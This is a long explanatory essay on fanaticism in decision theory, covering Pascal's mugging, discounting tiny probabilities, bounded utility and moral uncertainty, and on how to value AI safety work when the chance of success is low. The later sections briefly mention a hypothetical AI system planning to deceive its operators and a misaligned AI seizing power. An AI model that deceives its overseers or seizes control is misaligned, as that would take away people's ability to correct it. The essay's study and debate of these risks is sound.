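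| | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 10¹⁸ lives | 0 | 0 |
| Small project | 0 | 1 billion lives | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 1 billion lives | 0 | 0 |

The large project is obviously better, because it has 500 times the chance of creating a billion times as many lives. But if we include the distant galaxy, the large project gives a 50% chance of just over 10¹⁸ lives in total, and the small one gives a 50.1% chance of a billion. This is one of the devil's trades, and a timid person must refuse such a trade somewhere. When she does, she has to deny that the large project is better, and her only reason is the lives in another galaxy. If she instead adopts separability, the principle that unaffected lives never matter to the choice, she has to accept every trade in the chain and ends up with fanaticism.

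In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that separability cannot be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters. His example uses a St Petersburg game, W, that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Games X and Y each have the same chances as W of creating one fewer life (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is better than either. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy should be better than playing X here and Y there. But Russell connects the games with one extra coin toss. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. On tails, X and Y swap roles. X and Y each keep their original chances, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W, so the supposedly better pair is no better.

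A defender of fanaticism can restrict separability to options with finitely many possible results. The restricted principle avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But Russell doubts that we have a good reason to believe it. The natural reason is that unaffected lives are irrelevant, and this equally supports the unrestricted principle, which fails.

Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns the ancient Indus valley, about which archaeologists know little. It has three main premises:

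1. An option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some level. This is called stochastic dominance.
2. Known facts about the distant past do not affect which of two options is better.
3. If one option would not be better than another whatever we learned about some question, it is not better now.

The argument relies on a result in *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) about how uncertainty affects the first premise. Compare saving one life for certain with a 10% chance of saving 20. Neither option dominates when considered alone, because the safe one is more likely to save at least one life and the risky one is more likely to save 20. Now add the unknown value of everything else in the world. Suppose someone's uncertainty about that total follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak, with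 a scale of 1,000 lives. If they do nothing, the total has a 50% chance of exceeding the middle value of that distribution. The safe option raises this chance to 50.05% and the risky one to 50.10%.

This is because a certain gain of one life shifts the whole curve by one, while a 10% chance of gaining 20 lives shifts a tenth of it by 20. Where the curve is nearly flat over such distances, the 10% chance moves about twice as much probability past any given level. With this distribution, the risky option is more likely than the safe one to exceed every level, so it stochastically dominates.

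A critic who rejects fanaticism refuses some long shot. If she is uncertain enough about the Indus valley, the first premise implies that the long shot is better than the safe option. If she learned exactly how the valley's people had lived, the second premise would lead her to refuse the long shot again, whatever she found. Since she knows this in advance, the third premise implies that the long shot is not better now. Wilkinson thinks this contradiction is far more absurd than fanaticism.

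Russell shows that the first and third premises together imply that fanaticism is false, so an argument for fanaticism cannot rely on both. If fanaticism is true, some games like the St Petersburg game are better than any of their possible results. Suppose one of two such games has slightly larger prizes. That game stochastically dominates the other, so it is better. But once we learn what it paid, we have a finite prize, which is worth less than playing the other game. So whatever we learned, we would no longer judge that game better.

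Weaker versions of the third premise, combined with some other assumptions, still lead to fanaticism about either good or bad outcomes. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks that every consistent view is very strange. Wilkinson's arguments therefore show that critics of fanaticism have to give up something plausible, but so do its defenders.

### A rescue that is better for everyone

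Kowalczyk starts from what is good for each person, and so avoids galaxies and archaeology. A volcano threatens two islands, and a captain has time to sail to only one. He is certain to reach the small island, which has one inhabitant. The large island has two million, but he has only a one in a million chance of reaching it. Kowalczyk's own example has four people on the large island and a one in three chance, but his argument works with any numbers.

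Suppose nobody knows who is on which island, and every arrangement is equally likely. If the captain sails for the small island, each person has a 1 in 2,000,001 chance of being saved. If he sails for the large one, each has a 2 in 2,000,001 chance, so the large island is the better choice for everyone. Which people are on which island should make no difference, so the large island is also the better choice when the captain knows who is where.

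This is a serious challenge to anyone who ignores small probabilities. A person who normally ignores a one in a million chance would presumably still want to double her own chance of survival if she had to give up nothing for it. The premises contradict one another when infinitely many people might exist, as Russell's objections would suggest. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" has no single definite meaning in such cases, and that fanaticism is true on every reasonable way of making it definite. His argument also covers only rescues, whereas most of the value people hope for in a near-best future belongs to people who would otherwise never exist.

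### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the rule, named it Nicolausian discounting after him. Monton argues that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when only the decision-maker's own life is at stake. But how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if enough of them take good long shots, some will succeed.

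The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so a practical rule must allow a margin of error around a probability of zero. Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning would allow a margin around the new threshold, then another around that one, until a person could ignore everything.

The simple form of the rule also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose a good AI future has a 1% chance, and the threshold is one in a million. If a forecaster divides that future into a million equally likely versions, each has a chance of 1 in 100 million. She would then ignore every version and treat the whole 1% as zero, although she has learned nothing.

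Beckstead and Thomas repair this defect with a rule they call tail discounting, which ranks outcomes by value and sets aside only the extremes, except to break ties. A very good result counts unless the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold. Since the chance of some version of the good future is 1%, it counts however many versions there are.

Using a threshold still creates two problems. First, the rule ranks a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives no higher than a chance of creating one, if the first chance is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is just above it. Second, above the threshold, the rule favors long-shot bets as much as expected value does. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a person following the rule would give up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize, so the rule would reassure few people who dislike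 fanaticism.

Small risks can also add up. Yoaav Isaacs, in a reply to Smith, argued that people who ignore small probabilities could end up taking arbitrarily high risks for very little reward. For example, a button might pay one cent per press and have a 1 in 2 million chance of killing whoever presses it. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would ignore the danger each time. If she tries to press it two million times, she has about a 63% chance of dying. She could avoid this by considering all the presses together, but then whether she should press depends on which decisions she groups together.

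Ignoring tiny probabilities also conflicts with dominance reasoning. Suppose two vaccines are identical except that one also prevents a fatal reaction in one patient in 10 million. That vaccine is better for some patients and worse for none, but someone who ignores so small a chance must call the two equally good. Monton lets such differences break ties, as does tail discounting. But if the safer vaccine cost a cent more, there would be no tie, and someone who ignores the chance would choose the cheaper one.

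Petra Kosonen, who has written several papers on discounting, has argued that it exposes people to money pumps, series of trades that leave them worse off for certain. Suppose a woman has a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a final draw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a cure for malaria if it gets there. Her overall chance of winning the cure is 1 in 10 million, so she ignores it. For half a cent, a dealer offers to exchange her ticket for one that pays $10 if she reaches the final. That ticket is worth a cent to her, so she agrees. If she reaches the final, her old ticket would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning the cure. She counts a chance of that size, so she pays the dealer again to get the ticket back. Whatever happens, she ends up with what the first ticket would have given her, minus the fees. She could avoid this certain loss by refusing the second trade, but she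 would then be turning down a chance that she should count under her own rule.

People who accept these drawbacks and discount tiny probabilities may still need to consider distant generations. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen accepts that discounting avoids Pascal's mugging but does not think it defeats the case for giving the far future great weight.

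### Putting a ceiling on value

A person can count every probability and still refuse the mugger if there is a limit to how good any outcome can be. Suppose that creating or saving N happy lives has a utility of

U(N) = N/(N + 10¹⁵).

If a decision-maker assigns a utility of about 10⁻¹⁵ to saving one life, and a utility below 1 to saving any number of lives, she should never give up saving one life for a chance below about 1 in 10¹⁵, however many lives it could save. The figure 10¹⁵ is a choice, and using 10¹⁰ instead would raise the limit to 1 in 10¹⁰.

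Giving less weight to each additional unit of the prize is not enough. The formula T^(1−g), used earlier for extra years of life, grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit when g is below 1, so a long enough life can still make up for any probability, however small. Distorting the probabilities doesn't help either. If a cautious person treats a one in a million chance as one in a trillion, the mugger only has to offer a larger prize.

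A ceiling on utility makes very large goods nearly equal in value. Under the formula, 10²⁰ lives have a utility of 0.99999 and 10³⁰ lives almost exactly 1. Someone certain of the smaller future would not accept a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 of losing everything, even for ten billion times as many lives. Beckstead and Thomas give a starker example about a person's own life, with two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and a second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

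A ceiling also makes decisions, such as the woman's answer to the mugger, depend on how many lives exist in other galaxies. If there are b lives elsewhere, giving up one life is justified when the chance of an enormous prize is at least about 1/(b + 10¹⁵). This threshold is 1 in 10¹⁵ if there are no lives elsewhere, and falls to about 1 in 10²⁰ if there are 10²⁰, because saving one more life then adds so little.

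Russell describes two ways to remove this dependence. One is to give every region its own ceiling and add up the results, but then no number of lives in one galaxy could make up for a large loss in another. The other is to give n happy lives a utility of −2⁻ⁿ. Adding a known number of distant lives then multiplies every utility by the same amount, so it never changes a ranking. But if we extend the formula to miserable lives by making n negative, there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, which leads to fanaticism about avoiding harm. For example, a one in a million chance of 30 miserable lives is worse than 10 miserable lives for certain.

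Still, a ceiling on utility is compatible with the usual axioms of expected utility, avoids the St Petersburg paradox and lets a person judge now as she knows she would after learning more. Those who find its treatment of enormous populations intolerable will probably have to accept some form of fanaticism or a less complete rule.

### Leaving extreme cases open

Tarsney proposes a less complete rule. He thinks a person can rationally take or refuse a long shot like the mugger's. He suggests making stochastic dominance the only requirement of rational choice. Uncertainty about the rest of the world can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant, so the rule would still settle many ordinary choices.

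In the earlier example, this uncertainty made a 10% chance of saving 20 lives dominate saving one. It can justify much of what expected value recommends at moderate probabilities, but less at tiny ones, because a chance p of a prize cannot raise the probability of reaching any level by more than p. Suppose the woman's uncertainty about the value of everything else follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10¹⁵ lives. Saving one life for certain raises the chance of passing the middle value by about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of a prize of any size raises that chance by less, so it cannot dominate, and she may choose either option. At one in a million, a large enough prize does dominate, and she must take the gamble.

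The line between required and optional gambles is no longer arbitrary, but it depends on how uncertain she is. If the scale of her uncertainty were 10²⁵ lives, taking even the 1 in 10²⁰ chance could be required. By contrast, someone certain of how much value the rest of the world contained could refuse almost any risk, even an excellent one. Tarsney thinks such certainty is unreasonable for anyone who cares about the total value in the world. Russell points out that the rule also violates separability and never forbids the extreme gambles. The rule is therefore useful to people who want permission to ignore a mugger, but it doesn't tell them whether they should.

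### Uncertainty about moral theories

Someone who is unsure which of these views is right could average over them by multiplying each moral theory's score for an option by her credence in that theory, adding up the results and choosing the option with the highest total. Beckstead and Thomas show that this leads back to fanaticism if she gives any credence to a theory with no ceiling on value, because a weighted sum that includes one unlimited quantity is itself unlimited, however small the weight.

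The same problem arises for AI systems that follow several moral theories. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person in the right-hand room will die without help. The left-hand room has four residents, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian theory, which counts expected lives, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. A theory that treats rescuing the person in plain view as a near-absolute duty scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The robot has 99% credence in the utilitarian theory and 1% in the other. The averages are

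- left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98.

The robot goes right, so the theory with 1% credence has decided the matter.

Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements for the average. The first discards the most extreme scores before averaging, much as tail discounting sets aside extreme outcomes. The second compares the options by their median score, weighted by credence. Under the median rule, the robot goes left, and they prove that the rule is never fanatical in their sense. But it can ignore large minorities. If there are only two theories, one with 51% credence always determines the choice, even if that choice is catastrophic according to the other. Society might accept this in a robot that has to reflect majority opinion, but it is a poor way to treat serious moral doubts.

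### Three chances of a very good AI future

In the table, a person can either save one life for certain or take a chance of a very good AI future with 10³⁰ happy lives, none of which would otherwise exist. The last row assumes that she gives 99% credence to the limited utility formula and 1% to a theory with no limit, and that both theories put the same value on saving one life. All the rules give the same verdict when the chance of the very good future is 3%, but at 1 in 10²⁰ the verdict depends on the rule and often on a number she had to choose or guess.

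| Rule | 3% | One in a million | 1 in 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no limit | Take the chance | Take the chance | Take the chance, which is worth 10¹⁰ expected lives |
| Tail discounting below one in a million | Take the chance | Take the chance, though a slightly higher threshold would reverse this | Save the one life |
| Limited utility, N/(N + 10¹⁵) | Take the chance | Take the chance | Save the one life, unless more than about 10²⁰ lives exist elsewhere |
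| Stochastic dominance, with a background scale of 10¹⁵ lives | Take the chance | Take the chance | Either choice is permissible |
| Averaging over moral theories | Take the chance | Take the chance | Take the chance |

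## When one's own effort adds very little to the chance of success

In the comparison of decision rules, one person could create the whole chance of a very good future. Someone who works on AI safety or donates to it is rarely in that position. At most, she can slightly raise humanity's existing chance of survival, which is the good outcome here. How much she can raise it depends partly on how high it already is, so her effort can look almost pointless to people who think survival is very unlikely.

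### Death with dignity

On April 1, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced in a blog post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had a new strategy called "death with dignity". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) notes that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke but that Yudkowsky has stayed just as pessimistic since. A colleague explained at the time, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and one answer near the end were jokes.

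Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give AI systems goals that are safe for people. He imagines a researcher who finds signs that a new system may be planning to deceive its operators. Her managers ask what they should do, and nobody knows. The signs are uncertain and rival companies are close behind, so the project continues.

Someone who thinks humanity's chance of survival is tiny may see little reason to keep working, because doubling a tiny chance leaves it tiny. Yudkowsky suggests measuring progress by the log-odds of survival instead. A graph of the chance of survival against its log-odds is an S-shaped curve, which he calls the logistic success curve. It is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, and he places humanity far down the flat part at the bottom. Even there, each doubling of the odds adds the same amount to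 the log-odds, which he calls one bit of "dignity". He suggests that people try to earn these bits without becoming attached to the hope of survival.

Yudkowsky does not recommend giving up, since that would achieve nothing. He also warns against assuming that a plan can work because everyone will die if it can't. People who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption, he argues, and when they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume that away too. If each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being true, someone who makes four is planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 10,000. He thinks this argument could justify at most one such assumption, ever. If humanity does survive, he expects it to be because something unforeseen went well and people who had kept a realistic view were ready to use it.

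For the same reason, he rejects lying to the public or breaking other ethical rules to save the world. He expects such schemes to fail and to destroy the trust people would need if an unexpected hope appeared.

### What MIRI has said since

MIRI (2024) still thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent extinction. But the public and politicians had become more willing to discuss the danger after the release of ChatGPT, so MIRI gave first priority to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It admitted that this would very probably fail, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

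In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their core claim is that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. *Book Review* still finds a message of hope in the book, because people can choose not to build superintelligence. A contributor to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* likewise wants to separate the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions, from other probabilities called "p(doom)".

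Suppose superintelligence would kill everyone with 95% probability if someone built it. If governments have a 5% chance of stopping anyone from building it, and humanity survives if they succeed, humanity's overall chance of survival is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 10%. If governments have a 60% chance of stopping it, the overall chance of survival is 62%, even though the technology is just as dangerous.

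MIRI has kept to this position. MIRI (2025) described its turn from technical research to "raising an alarm", and MIRI (2026) called catastrophe the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI says on its website that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. Support for slowing down has grown since 2022. In a recent update, MIRI mentions calls for a potential slowdown from the heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees.

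Opinion within MIRI varies more than these statements suggest. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. But in a survey about a year before the 2022 post, the five MIRI researchers who replied put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. These five may not represent the whole staff.

They also disagree about the reasons. In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky is on record as doubting that civilisation in its present form could solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. Soares thinks the technical problem is much like others scientists have mastered, and is pessimistic because almost nobody is working on the hard parts. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought it had more to offer through research.

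Wei Dai has argued with MIRI about strategy since 2011 and thinks it is overconfident about how hard alignment is. He puts the chance of doom from failed alignment at 50%. Even if alignment succeeds, he puts the chance of doom at 50%, counting the loss of most of the future's potential value as doom. That leaves a 25% chance of a good outcome, and he thinks the danger is more than enough to justify a pause.

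### What doubling the odds is worth

The value of earning a bit of dignity depends on where humanity is on the curve. If L is the natural logarithm of the odds, the chance of survival is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

The slope of the curve is the derivative of p with respect to L, which is e^(−L)/(1 + e^(−L))², or p(1 − p). A small gain of ΔL in the log-odds therefore raises the chance of survival by about

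p(1 − p) × ΔL.

The slope is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.0001 at p = 0.01%, so the same small gain in log-odds adds only about 1/2,500 as much to the chance of survival at the lower probability.

Doubling the odds is too large a change for this approximation. The chance rises from p to exactly 2p/(1 + p), a gain of p(1 − p)/(1 + p).

| Chance of survival before | After the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
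|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 46.2% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

If survival is what matters, these doublings are not equally valuable, and maximising log-odds can even lead someone to choose a lower chance of survival. Suppose one plan gives humanity a chance known to be 0.5%. Another will turn out to give either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, so its overall chance is 0.55%. The average log-odds, in base 10, are −2.30 for the first plan and −2.50 for the second, so a person who maximises average log-odds would choose the first, although humanity is more likely to survive with the second. She might also avoid finding out whether the second plan's chance is 0.1% or 1%, because she would expect its log-odds to fall from −2.26 to an average of −2.50 once she knew.

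Log-odds are easier to defend as a guide to a single step when many more steps will follow. Suppose ten projects each double the odds of success, starting from a 0.01% chance. Together they raise the chance to 9.3%, but with only nine of them it would reach 4.9%. A project that adds 0.01 percentage points on its own therefore adds about 4.4 points if the other nine also succeed. A gambler who expects to place many bets has a similar reason to think about the percentage by which her money grows, even if she ultimately wants dollars. But Yudkowsky expected only a handful of projects to earn a few bits each, and in that case the early doublings add little to the chance of success.

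The measure also doesn't indicate how hard it is to double the chance. Doubling a chance of 0.01% might take only one good idea, because hardly anyone has tried, or it might be impossible, because several things would have to change at once. Nobody could tell from experience whether a project had moved the chance from 0.01% to 0.02%.

### Planning for the hopeful model

Few people should be certain that the chance of survival is 0.01%. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a pessimistic model with that figure, and 10% to a hopeful model in which the chance is 30%. Her overall credence in survival is about 3%. She is considering work that would double the odds whichever model is right. The expected gain is

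- from the pessimistic model, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 percentage points
- from the hopeful model, 0.1 × 16.15 = 1.615 percentage points.

The hopeful model accounts for over 99% of the gain, even though she thinks it is probably wrong. So she should mostly choose work that would help if it is right.

She might choose differently if she went by average log-odds. Suppose one project triples the odds of survival only in the pessimistic model, and another raises them by a fifth only in the hopeful one. The first adds over 50 times as much to her average log-odds, but the second adds about 22 times as much to the chance of survival (0.40 percentage points against 0.018). A person who assumes the pessimistic model is right and measures progress in log-odds will probably choose the wrong project.

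She gives the hopeful model the probability that her evidence supports, and she still counts what her plan does if the model is wrong. This separates her reasoning from the kind Yudkowsky warns against, though she too plans for a world she does not expect to live in. Some of her evidence can come from three questions Kraus asks: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could really defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have settled none of them. She can use a hopeful model based on these questions to decide what to work on. If an AI would struggle to seize power, tighter security and cheap monitoring systems could help a lot. If public alarm grows before the most dangerous systems arrive, draft laws and treaties may be useful.

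She is thinking wishfully if she starts with a scheme she likes and then looks for a world in which it would work, or if she keeps her credence in the hopeful model at 10% after bad news. Suppose she sees evidence that is five times as likely under the pessimistic model as under the hopeful one. Her credence in the hopeful model should fall to about 2%. That model would still supply about 97% of the gain from doubling the odds, but the total gain would fall from 1.6 percentage points to less than 0.4. She might still choose the same safety project, but she would have less reason to prefer it to a project against some other danger.

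Uncertainty about the models is also a reason to refuse desperate schemes, and it makes "we're all dead anyway" a dangerous premise even for someone who is 90% sure of it. Suppose a scheme has a 1% chance of ensuring survival, in either model, and a 99% chance of destroying whatever hope there was. To someone certain of the pessimistic model, it would seem an excellent bet, raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 1%. But for someone with 10% credence in the hopeful model, it cuts that chance from 3% to 1%.

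### Playing to one's outs

Some readers accepted Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds but disliked his slogan. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the writer landfish proposes a replacement from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. If she will otherwise lose next turn, and two of the 40 cards left in her deck would save her, she should play as if she will draw one of them. She knows that her chance is only 5%, but cautious play would give her no chance of winning.

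Landfish thinks this is Yudkowsky's strategy with a better name, since "dying with dignity" suggests a patient who has accepted death. Landfish had also spoken to a leading alignment researcher who felt less motivated after hearing from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail.

Commenters objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. What looks like an out may not be one, and people may be able to think of only a small share of the real ones. One out might be that the danger is less severe than it seems. Suppose the card player gives up her defences to play for her two cards, but there is a 10% chance that her opponent's next attack is too weak to beat those defences. She has given up a 10% chance of surviving the turn for a 5% chance of winning. Careful play was better if she would win more than half the time after surviving.

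Landfish admits knowing of no outs at present, so playing to them mostly means looking for some. It can also mean working on something several possible outs would require. For example, if survival needs both an international agreement and a new technical method, a researcher can work on the method without believing that the agreement is likely. If the agreement has a 10% chance, and her work raises the chance of having the method in time by five percentage points, she adds half a percentage point to the chance of having both. She would be deceiving herself only if she assumed the agreement would happen and counted her contribution as the full five points.

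### The probability of making a difference

Critics sometimes call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging because its chance of success seems negligible. Defenders often reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not negligible, but the criticism is about the chance that the work would prevent one. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and a stranger promises to turn it aside with his mind for $100. The high chance of impact does not make it any more likely that he can do so.

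As with the engineer and her test for deceptive behaviour, the decision depends on the chance that the good outcome happens only because of one's action, called the difference-making probability. A high risk of catastrophe is neither necessary nor sufficient for the difference-making probability to be worth acting on. If a catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, a project that removes a tenth of that risk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it.

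Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety for their whole careers, and together they raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. On average, each of them adds

0.01/10,000 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Kraus gives the world's population as 8.3 billion, so one career saves 8,300 lives in expectation, even if people who do not yet exist count for nothing. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, as in the earlier comparison with the mugger, someone who donated $3 million over her career would save 600. The safety career is better by a factor of about 14 without any astronomical numbers.

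The one percentage point is only a guess. If the true gain is a hundredth of a point, as when the odds double in the pessimistic model, each career saves 83 lives in expectation and the donor does more good. An average can also mislead someone who is deciding whether to join. If the group's effect grows with the square root of its size, the last person to join adds only half the average. But a newcomer with a rare skill, or a job close to someone who makes important decisions, might add many times the average.

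### Votes, jet engines and insurance

People often act on probabilities this small, such as when they vote. In a close national election with 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million. Suppose it is 1 in 10 million, and the better party would make each of 20 million people $500 better off. The total benefit is $10 billion, so the expected benefit of a vote for that party is $1,000. As the electorate grows, the chance of being decisive falls but the number of people who benefit rises, so the expected benefit stays roughly the same.

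Pilots also practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for them before take-off, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 hours of flight and engine failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. A pilot will probably never need this practice, but few passengers would call it foolish. Similarly, people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and astronomers track asteroids, although the chance of a collision large enough to threaten humanity is at most about one in a million per century.

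These comparisons show that a probability of one in a million is not too small to act on. They do not show that the figure for AI safety is correct, because that figure, unlike those for elections and engines, is not based on a record of past cases. A well-supported chance of one in a billion may therefore be a better reason to act than a made-up chance of one in a million.

Insurance also differs in that the insurer pays the buyer if her house burns down, so a small premium protects her from ruin. A donation to safety research pays the donor nothing if a catastrophe happens, and it probably won't prevent one. People who want to be sure they have done some good therefore have less reason to donate than to buy insurance.

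Defenders can answer that a collective effort should be judged by its combined chance of success. All 10,000 workers together have a one in a hundred chance of making the difference, which is too large to call Pascalian. A dam is safe because many engineers and inspectors did their jobs, and we don't judge each person's work by whether it had a decent chance of preventing a flood alone. Yudkowsky similarly thinks an effort resembles Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability, and that a small contribution to a promising route is ordinary.

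This is a good answer for people who really are pursuing a common plan, but it is easy to abuse, because anyone can count a hopeless action as part of some larger effort that will probably achieve something. Someone whose letters to an AI company go unopened does not become useful by counting himself among its critics. Each person still has to ask what the group would achieve without her.

### The chance of doing harm

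AI safety workers may reduce the chance of survival, just as voters may support the wrong party. Many people in the field think some respected projects make a catastrophe more likely, but they disagree about which ones. MIRI recounts that its own founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

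A shared mistake is worse than 10,000 separate ones, because separate mistakes partly cancel. Suppose the 10,000 workers all follow one strategy. There is a 60% chance that it is sound and raises the chance of survival by three percentage points, and a 40% chance that it backfires and lowers it by two. The expected gain is

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 percentage point.

Each worker's one-in-a-million figure is now the average of a larger chance of helping and a smaller but considerable chance of doing harm. If the strategy has only a 40% chance of being sound, the expected gain is zero, and below 40% the work does more harm than good in expectation. A person who wants to join should therefore consider whether the strategy is sound before worrying that one in a million is too small.

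Publicity can backfire too. In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Wei Dai worried that MIRI might stake its reputation on alignment being very hard. If researchers then appeared to make progress, the public might stop listening to MIRI's other warnings and distrust everyone else who had called for a pause. Other participants replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it is wrong. They are right that MIRI should be honest, but Dai's worry is a good reason for it to make clear how uncertain its claims are.

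Slogans about long odds carry the same danger. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out that it is much easier to invent a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem. If 98 of every 100 readers respond with modest, useful work and the other two with reckless schemes, each doing 50 times as much harm as one useful reader does good, the slogan does more harm than good. Another commenter advised people not to get too clever, and suggested promoting alignment research, persuading friends and volunteering on existing projects. These actions can also go wrong, but other people can usually notice and correct the mistakes, which is much harder after a secret campaign against an AI company.
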